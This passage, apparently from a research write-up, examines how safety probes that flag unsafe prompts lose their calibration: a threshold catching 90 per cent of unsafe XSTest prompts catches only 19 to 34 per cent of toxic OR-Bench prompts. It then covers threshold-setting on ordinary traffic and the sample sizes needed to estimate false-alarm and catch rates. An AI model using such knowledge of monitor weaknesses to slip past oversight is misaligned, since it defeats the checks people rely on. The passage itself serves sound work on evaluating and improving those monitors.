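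Thresholds can also fail when only the data change. For each base model, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts. On the same model, that threshold caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The AUROC can also be higher on easy test data than on difficult cases. When Tsatsos compared toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead of alarming but harmless ones, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944.

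An operator can correct part of the problem without labels by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the studied model's ordinary traffic. If attacks are rare, this flags about 1 per cent of harmless inputs. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, however, the operator needs about 3,000 inputs known to be harmless, with no false alarms among them.

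Estimating the share of attacks caught requires labelled attacks. With 50 of them and a true share of 75 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 75 per cent from 39 per cent but not from 70 per cent.
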